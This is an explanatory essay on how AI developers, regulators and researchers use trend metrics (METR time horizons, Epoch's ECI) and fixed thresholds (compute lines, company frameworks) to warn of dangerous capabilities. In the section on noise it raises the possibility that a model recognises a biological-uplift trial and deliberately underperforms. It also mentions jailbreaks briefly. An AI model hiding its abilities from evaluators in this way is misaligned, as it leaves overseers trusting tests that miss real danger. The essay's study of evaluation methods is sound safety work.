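# Trend metrics and threshold indicators as warnings about AI capability

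## What trend metrics and threshold indicators are

Trend metrics and threshold indicators are two kinds of measure that AI developers, governments and outside researchers use to get warning of dangerous AI capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions. The dangerous ones include coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, and carrying out AI research without human help. Warning matters because some countermeasures are slow to build. For example, protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft could take a lot of advance planning, according to Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).

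A trend metric tracks a quantity over repeated measurements, so a reader can see both its level and its rate of change. A threshold indicator shows only whether the quantity has reached a level set in advance. A car's fuel gauge is a trend metric, and its low-fuel lamp is a threshold indicator. Threshold indicators are also commonly called tripwires, though Karnofsky uses that word for the dangerous capability itself. His tripwires are part of if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a stated capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready.

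### Quantities that researchers track

The time horizon is a trend metric from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It is the length of task that a model completes on its own at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length means the working time a skilled person would need. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's figures, presents the key idea as measuring capability on an outside scale that readers can interpret easily. The study also ties the figure to METR's particular suite of software tasks, so a four-hour horizon does not establish that a model can complete four hours of legal or laboratory work.

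Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how badly a model predicts text or code that it did not see in training, so lower is better. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the evaluator takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, computes −log *p*, and averages over the whole text. With natural logarithms, a value of 2.3 corresponds to guessing among about ten equally likely tokens. It is hard to tell how much a given drop matters because, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, the number has a meaning in information theory but does not directly describe performance on any real task.

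The trend a reader sees also depends on which quantity is measured. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use the same coding models. One checks the output every few hours and cares about the share of it that is correct. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can complete with tolerable errors. The first engineer's curve must flatten as it approaches 100%, while the second engineer's can keep climbing. Benchmark designers usually want a score that ranks models in the right order, but someone reading a rate of change needs the distances between scores to be meaningful.

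### The parts of a threshold indicator

A threshold indicator needs a quantity, a level of that quantity, and a rule for declaring the level reached. Laws about computing power include all three. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order of 2023, reversed in January 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting duties, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The quantity is training compute, the level is the number stated in the law or order, and the rule is a calculation the developer can do before the model exists.

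Company thresholds tend to be looser. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for the dangers that the company tracks. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. One way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, in OpenAI's wording, is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". This roughly names a quantity and a level but doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". Google DeepMind's equivalent thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Its cyber level, quoted in full in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), refers to enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected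 harm at severe scale".

Some threshold indicators are incomplete. In mid-2025, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, the developer xAI had named the benchmarks it would use to track dangerous capabilities but had not decided which scores would trigger which responses. The indicator had a quantity to measure but no level, so no result on those benchmarks could have set it off.

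The rule for declaring that a model has crossed a threshold is easy to overlook, but it can determine the result. OpenAI assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold in documents called Capabilities Reports, as its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The Decoder reports that an internal advisory group makes recommendations on safeguards and management makes the final decision. The result also depends on the burden of proof. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that preliminary results for Astra, a model it had not yet released, were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. When test results are inconclusive, a rule that counts the threshold as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise gives the opposite answer to a rule that requires proof of crossing. Developers have leaned towards the first, more cautious rule for biological weapons. Transformer's *AI is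 advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to models in 2025 without being able to prove that the models posed the risk.

### The dangerous ability and the score that stands in for it

The company wording above describes abilities, which evaluators cannot measure directly. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or regulator judges that stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to take over the whole job of a junior researcher who works for the company only remotely. Evaluators instead use scores on tasks that they hope will stand in for that ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized the lack of a link between the scores and the thresholds. It found a precise number in only one of Anthropic's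 capability thresholds, with no indication of how the company would measure it, and asked for indicators that correspond to the tests being run.

If a model fails an easy test, it very probably falls below the threshold for a dangerous capability, but passing is only weak evidence that it has reached the threshold. A model that answers exam questions about pathogens may still be far from able to guide an amateur through producing one. Karnofsky therefore proposes limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Passing would still not prove that the model could cause harm outside a controlled test, but there would be no practical way to resolve the remaining doubt. He argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that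 the model has the capability and act on that assumption.

A developer who wants warning before a model reaches a capability threshold can set an alert threshold, a lower level on a test that the model is meant to reach first. How much lower to set it is largely guesswork. *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no consensus on which capabilities are necessary for humans to lose control of AI systems, or on what level of each is critical, so nobody can say how much margin an alert leaves for that risk.

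"The model has not crossed the threshold" can mean that a score was below a cutoff, or that people reviewed a body of evidence and judged the ability absent. A model can score below the cutoff and still be judged to have the ability, or score above it and be judged to lack it.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that the time horizon of a developer's best model starts at 4 hours and doubles every 4 months. The developer tests its newest model every 2 months, and the threshold is 32 hours. Suppose also, for now, that the measurements are perfect. After *t* months the horizon in hours is

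H(t) = 4 × 2^(t/4)

and the two kinds of indicator give the following.

| Month | Time horizon (hours) | Doublings since month 0 | 32 hours reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.5 | no |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | no |
| 6 | 11.3 | 1.5 | no |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | no |
| 10 | 22.6 | 2.5 | no |
| 12 | 32 | 3 | yes |

Even here, the date depends on the rule for declaring the threshold reached. The last reading is exactly 32, and the table counts "at or above" as reached. If the rule were "above", the indicator would not have switched to yes until month 14, when the horizon would have been about 45 hours.

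Doubling time is a convenient way to state the speed of anything that grows by a constant factor. A doubling time of four months means growth of eight times a year, and seven months means a little over three times. Dividing the time between any two readings by the number of doublings, log₂(later reading ÷ earlier reading), gives an estimate. From month 4 to month 12, the horizon goes from 8 hours to 32, which is two doublings in eight months, or a doubling time of four months.

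The invented rate is close to measured ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report, puts the doubling time of METR's horizon at about seven months over 2019 to 2025, with signs of a later speed-up. For cyber tasks alone, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Two newer models then performed well above both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark a new, faster trend. The example is less realistic in assuming that anybody could measure a horizon of 32 hours well. In May 2026, Anterola and colleagues noted that the leading models could complete all but a few of METR's tasks, which was making the measure less reliable.

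On an ordinary chart, the example looks slow and then sudden, because the first six months add about 7 hours and the last six add about 21. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 4 hours to 8 takes up as much room as the step from 16 to 32. The curve becomes a straight line that climbs half a doubling per test, and a change in the growth rate shows up as a bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of METR's horizon, fits a single straight line to data from 2023 onward, and checks whether lines with a bend or a jump fit better. It uses the ECI without taking a logarithm. The ECI already tracks the logarithm of training compute closely, as Fogelson and colleagues observe, so equal steps in the index correspond roughly to equal multiples of compute.

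### Noise, false alarms and missed alarms

Real test results include measurement noise, the part of a result that would change if the evaluators repeated the test with other tasks or other runs of the same model. At month 10 of the example, the true horizon is 22.6 hours, but a noisy test might return 19 or 33. A reading of 33 would produce a false alarm, because the indicator would say yes while the true horizon was still below the 32-hour level. A missed alarm is the opposite error, where the true horizon has passed 32 hours but the test returns 29 and the indicator stays at no.

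In Anthropic's trials of how much its models help experts with biological protocols, results came close to the threshold the company had set in advance, a twofold improvement. Anterola and colleagues report a 1.82-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Claude Opus 4.5. The company later judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the later drop may be noise.

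The retreat may instead occur because a model recognises the trial and underperforms in it, a possibility the same authors raise. This would not be noise in the sense used here, since repeating the trial would not average it out. Repetition also would not fix a test that is a poor stand-in for the dangerous ability. Both problems can still produce a missed alarm.

A developer can reduce missed alarms by lowering the threshold or by adopting a "cannot rule out" rule, but either change produces more false alarms. How many extra false alarms are worth accepting depends on what the developer does in response to an alarm. A false alarm that leads to an extra round of testing is less disruptive than one that halts a training run.

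### Four questions, and indicators that are both

The choice between a trend metric and a threshold indicator depends on how much information a yes-or-no signal discards, how measurement noise affects each kind, what each shows about how fast a model is approaching the threshold, and which of them leads people to make a decision.

Many real indicators combine features of both kinds. The time horizon is a trend metric with a fixed cut-off built into it, the 50% success rate. A threshold can also be set on a rate of change. For AI systems that speed up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of progress five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure progress as the slope of a company's ECI scores between two of its leading models at least three months apart, and divide it by that company's baseline slope. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described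 in April 2026, they calculate a ratio of 2.66. The same scores give a trend metric if readers see the ratio and can compare it with the next model's, and a threshold indicator if readers learn only that the threshold was not crossed.

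## The case for fixed thresholds

The case for fixed thresholds starts from the decisions that a warning is supposed to inform. A company can follow a model's test scores for months, but it must eventually release the model or hold it back. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it goes ahead, even if it has never said how much would be too much. On this view, there is always a limit, and people can only choose whether and when to state it.

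Stating a limit early matters because, by the time a model exists, its developer has paid for the training and has strong incentives to argue that whatever risk the tests show is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues expect a limit set beforehand to make that argument harder. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical promise from 2020 to pause AI development if a system showed what looked like deception or only pretended to share its developers' aims. According to the post, models have since done or nearly done these things, and companies should now act as if they had made the promise. The example is a bit too convenient, since its writer chose the promise knowing what later models did. Still, it's plausible that people get used to capabilities they would once have treated as a reason to stop.

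Once a company can no longer argue about the level, it has more reason to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues concede, so somebody else needs to check the measurements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving independent auditors access to companies' confidential information so that they can compare what a company does with its own published policies, the law and industry best practice. That comparison is much easier if the company has set a level in its policy than if it has promised to watch a trend and use good judgement.

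### From a threat to a safeguard

Karnofsky helped METR develop if-then commitments in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. According to GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Karnofsky explained the reasoning behind such commitments in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer that follows one commitment from start to finish.

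The threat in his example is a model that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to make one. A widely available adviser would greatly increase the number of people who know how.

The tripwire capability is the ability to interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the primer's notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%.

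If a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and must store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it.

Both safeguards are hard to build, which is the reason to commit to them early. In 2024 users could still "jailbreak" leading models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get past their refusals, and nobody had a reliable fix. Anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training, so publishing or losing the weights defeats both safeguards. A company that expects its models to reach the tripwire in two years can work backwards from that date to decide what staff and security it needs now. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams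 had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

The primer also presents the commitment as a compromise between people who disagree about the future. Those who expect the capability soon can expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive can expect little to be required beyond testing. The compromise is attractive, but it relies on both sides trusting the tests, and Karnofsky grants that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. People who think the danger is huge and imminent may find any such scheme too lax.

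### Where the level comes from

The choice of 10% over 5% or 20% looks arbitrary, as would any number in a commitment like this. Karnofsky replies that companies aren't waiting for a full cost-benefit analysis before they build larger systems, so they shouldn't wait for one before committing to safeguards. He argues that they should make educated guesses and refine them.

He does use criteria to constrain the guesses. A good tripwire needs a plausible story about how the harm would happen, and the safeguards against it must be hard enough to need preparation. He also looks for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He leaves out fraud, for example, because banks would probably invest in better detection after the first incidents, before the losses became overwhelming. These criteria give good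 reasons to have a threshold for one danger and not another, but they don't do much to settle where on the scale it should go.

Koessler and colleagues offer a more principled way to find the level. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

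To get from one kind to the other, analysts need a risk model, an account of the steps between a capability and the harm. Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator will accept a model's release only if it adds at most one successful attack per thousand years, and that analysts expect two serious attempts a year. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 2 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. Evaluators would set the capability threshold at the level of ability that produces this increase. If there are really twenty attempts a year, the permitted increase shrinks to 0.005 percentage points, and the capability threshold should be lower.

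Nobody knows these inputs well. Anterola and colleagues note that sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that analysts cannot check estimates of their frequency or success against a record. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds to give their choices a principled basis, and use them to help set capability thresholds. They recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably than risks.

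Even a rough risk estimate can correct some mistakes. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict. Thresholds set separately for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, may also allow very different amounts of risk without anyone intending it. Expressing both risks in expected deaths or dollars would show the difference.

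### Danger that rises gradually

A model just below a threshold is almost as dangerous as one just above it, so treating them very differently can seem odd. One answer is to use several thresholds. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use a similar system, with a middle tier in which a company may proceed only after taking further measures or notifying a regulator. Critics have called the British middle tier vague, so adding one for AI may just move some of the difficulty there.

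The other answer is to reserve fixed thresholds for dangers that suit them. The Carnegie Endowment primer concedes that if-then commitments fit badly where harm builds up over many small incidents, and that it may work better to notice and react to such harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a danger, one of which is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". A fixed threshold seems right to me for the theft of model weights, because nobody can take stolen weights back.

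People still disagree about which dangers should have thresholds. Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires include the ability to make professional persuasion dramatically cheaper, measured, for example, by the cost of changing one vote. Four months later, OpenAI decided to handle persuasion outside its framework.

### How companies word their thresholds

Thresholds of this kind are now common. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR examined twelve published company policies and found capability thresholds in nine. Nine also had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

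The three leading developers describe roughly the same danger in their lower thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold, from April 2026, covers a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's High level, from April 2025, covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, covers a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" (uplift means added ability), resulting in severe expected harm.

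OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds are similar, but the companies would have to show different things. OpenAI's covers what the model enables a novice to do. Google DeepMind's also requires additional expected harm, which depends on how many people would try and what obstacles they would face. The same test results could therefore cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

Words like "significantly" and "meaningful" are also open to interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all of them scored below 25%. Anthropic had trouble with its own wording in April 2026, when it wrote in a report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed the lower biological threshold. The higher threshold concerns weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes,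 and Anthropic admitted that, on a literal reading, many existing models already gave "significant help". It said that this reading did not match the risks the policy was about. It revised the higher threshold the next month, and another version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

Defenders of thresholds can say that this is a reason to write better ones. Karnofsky designed his limit evals partly for this purpose, since describing the hardest feasible test helps clarify what level of ability the writer had in mind. A published threshold, even a poor one, also gives outsiders something to compare with the next version. Both replies seem fair, but they defend a kind of threshold that most companies haven't adopted. If a company can decide what "significant" means after it sees the results, the threshold gives little protection against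 the motivated reasoning it was supposed to prevent.

### A common line for rivals

A company that holds to a strict threshold while its competitors don't may lose business to them. Early if-then commitments dealt with this through escape clauses. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Such clauses are understandable, but if every company has one, a single careless release could lead them all to loosen their commitments.

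A shared threshold would reduce the pressure. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed common floors, which are minimum trigger points that companies would measure in the same way and any company could tighten. They made the most progress on cyberattacks, where their lowest floor uses a simulated corporate network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole attack at least some of the time, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

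They chose "at least some of the time" because it is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which somebody would have to defend. The wording also matched a visible change. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, and then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Both models would have crossed that floor, but only OpenAI actually had a cyber threshold for its model to cross.

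I don't think this avoids the problem of arbitrary levels, because the token budget is itself a chosen number. Success rises with the budget and shows no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens may succeed with more. The statistical rule is also flawed. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval (a range of success rates compatible with the results) to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with the type of interval they use, a single success is enough. One completion in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25% at the usual 95% confidence. A stricter rule would need a minimum rate above zero, which someone would have to justify.

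For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin for a usable floor. No existing test combines coverage of the whole path from planning to release, room for models to improve, and validation across companies. They say a floor should eventually measure whether AI helps with the physical and hands-on stages that currently stop most attackers.

The minimum threshold for AI research, progress at five times the normal rate for three months, comes from comparing the companies' wording. Anthropic's threshold involves doubling the rate of progress, which over a year adds 12 months' worth of progress beyond the trend. OpenAI's involves five times the rate for "several months". If "several" means three, this also adds (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months' worth. Anterola and colleagues adopt the five-fold version because a model would need more advanced capabilities to trigger it, so every company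 should be able to accept it as a minimum.

No regulator can yet enforce minimum standards like these. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them. As Anterola and colleagues note, the law punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks but doesn't hold them to a shared minimum. A company with a vague framework therefore has fewer specific commitments that it could be fined for breaking.

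### Compute thresholds in law

The 10²⁵-operation line in the EU's AI Act avoids the problem of wording, because a developer can check it by arithmetic. Suppose a company plans to run 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Thirty days is about 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds, so the total is

10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

and the company knows before training starts that the finished model will fall at about the legal line. No test of capability can give an answer this early, because there is no model to test.

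Compute is a rough guide to capability, since much of AI's recent improvement has come from training with more of it. A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

But the relationship between compute and capability changes. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without major new training runs. On the simulated corporate network, too, an attempt with more tokens can succeed where a shorter one fails, and the extra computation doesn't count as training. Models below a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ can therefore become more dangerous. The threshold can also cover large models that turn out to be harmless.

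Koessler and colleagues accept that compute is a very imperfect proxy for risk and conclude that no one should use it to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and base the release decision on capability thresholds, informed by estimates of risk. This works well for a large but harmless model, since its developer only has to do some extra testing. But a small, dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations would not trigger the presumption, so someone would have to notice it in another way.

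## The case for tracking a quantity over time

The first reason to track a trend is that nobody knows in advance which level of AI ability is dangerous. When METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) chose one month, or 167 working hours, as the level to forecast towards. An AI that beat most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries, and a month is also about when a new employee starts to be useful. These are mainly reasons to expect economic value. Kwa, West and colleagues wrote only that they could not rule out a catastrophe when they discussed harm. A week or a year would also have been a reasonable choice of horizon.

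A series of readings stays useful wherever the right threshold turns out to be. One reader can set it at 40 hours and another at 167, using the same published figures. METR also releases its data and analysis code, so a reader who thinks 50% success is too low a bar can calculate results for a stricter one. If an incident shows that the danger began at 10 hours, a developer with a series can look up which of its models had passed 10 hours, and when, whereas a developer who recorded only that every model was below 32 hours would have to test them all again.

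OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar case for tracking how far AI speeds up AI research, and calls for laws that would make companies measure this and publish the results. OpenAI has also published a record of its models' falling log-perplexity and, as the blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196*, asked other companies to do the same.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The original 170 ranged from picking the shell script out of four files, which takes a person three seconds, to projects that take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

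METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. For example, attempts of two and eight hours have a geometric mean of four hours and an ordinary mean of five. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that nobody had been timed on.

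A model then attempts every task several times, using software that lets it run code and use other tools. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. METR now uses six, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR marks each run as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. On the eight-hour research tasks, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

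Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. For each model, the fit estimates *h*, the 50% time horizon, and β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%.

Suppose, with invented results, that a model tries eight tasks at each of three lengths, six times each.

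| Time a person needs | Successes in 48 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 24 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 11 | 23% |

With logarithms to base 2, the best fit has *h* = 4 hours and β ≈ 0.61. The 80% horizon is the length *t* at which β × (log h − log t) equals 1.39, since σ(1.39) is 0.8. That length is 1.39 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 2.3 doublings below four hours, or about 49 minutes. The gap is realistic because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

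The horizon is a continuous metric calculated from 144 passes and fails. Each task works like a small threshold indicator, and the horizon can take intermediate values because the tasks have different lengths. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure ability describes an alternative that keeps the model's full score on each task and estimates how long a person would need to match it. This is much more efficient statistically, but evaluators would have to know how human scores rise with time on every task, which is harder to measure than a single point on that curve. Some tasks also have only right and wrong answers.

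Equal steps along the axis also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analyses results from 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. It finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

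### How the ECI joins benchmarks together

A single benchmark can't provide a long series. Early models score close to zero on it, later ones close to 100%, and it separates only the models in between. Epoch AI gets around this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Nobody knows any of these numbers beforehand. A computer searches for the set of values that best reproduces all the scores at once, and the resulting *C*, on a suitable scale, is the model's ECI.

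Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a new one 150, with *a* = 0.1 for both. Three models with capabilities of 130, 150 and 170 would score about 73%, 95% and 99% on the old benchmark, and 12%, 50% and 88% on the new one. The new benchmark separates the second and third models, which the old one barely distinguishes. Because the same models were tested on both, their results show how much harder the new benchmark is. The method would still place all three models on one scale if the first had not been tested on the new benchmark and the third had not been tested on the old one.

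METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, while the ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models perform on it. Epoch AI therefore doesn't have to pay people to take the tests, but ECI scores have no natural unit. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

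### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon also leaves out what the model costs to run. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that if costs grow faster than horizons, part of the apparent progress comes from higher spending. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost and avoids pass/fail scoring. An AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own) keeps improving something, and METR records how much progress each dollar buys. Agents tend to beat people at small budgets and fall behind at large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two have made equal progress.

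METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR interviewed two of the most prolific ones and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

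Six models then started from the record of March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300.

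A pass/fail test with a 2% threshold would have failed all six models and hidden the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.1. The graded result shows that the newer models were better, but that their contribution was small compared with roughly $250,000 of human work on the contest. The graded result still needed human judgement. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting, because some of the rest was too closely fitted to the exact target.

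The dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human progress. If each 1% costs people $10,000, the horizons rise to $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5. At $1,000, they fall to $120 and $160, reversing the models' order. The measure also doesn't account for people and agents working together, and it has no finite value once agents beat people at every budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that newer models than those tested could change the picture.

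### Tidy tasks and a few human testers

Critics have mostly targeted the time horizon because it is the best known of these metrics. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten society. METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, and rarely penalize a single mistake. When METR rated the tasks for "messiness", no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He also estimates that around a third of the software tasks in METR's main set had public solutions online that models could have learned during training.

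Kwa and colleagues accept that models do worse on messier tasks, but reply that success on those tasks rose at a similar rate to success on less messy ones, with no sign of a plateau. This is a good defence of the measured rate of improvement, but a much weaker defence of the length of task a model is said to manage at a given time. The chart doesn't show whether a model can do 32 hours of real work.

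Evidence from inside AI companies supports both sides. Naam compares benchmark-based projections with success rates on actual research work. He estimates that the length of task AI can complete with 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The projections are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively, but they are converted from scores on a capability index, so some of the gap may come from converting those scores into hours. OpenAI's figures show fast improvement from a low base. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

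The same criticism applies to the ECI and similar indices. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's internal version measures tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

Witkin's other main complaint is about the people who supplied the human times. METR recruited them largely through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also gave bonuses for speed.

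METR (2026) replies, in a note by one of the paper's main authors, that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual times hardly affect the long-run trend. METR also concedes that most of the longer tasks have no human times, which matters more for recent models. If it consistently misjudged the length of these tasks, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

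The level depends even more on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a horizon of eight contractor-hours would correspond to about 27 to 96 minutes of a maintainer's time. METR recommends thinking of its horizons as the time a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project would need.

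### Why 50%?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objects to the 50% success rate because an employee who failed at half of their assignments would not keep the job for long. METR agrees that some jobs need success rates of 98% or more, and that a four-hour horizon does not mean people can hand AI every task shorter than four hours.

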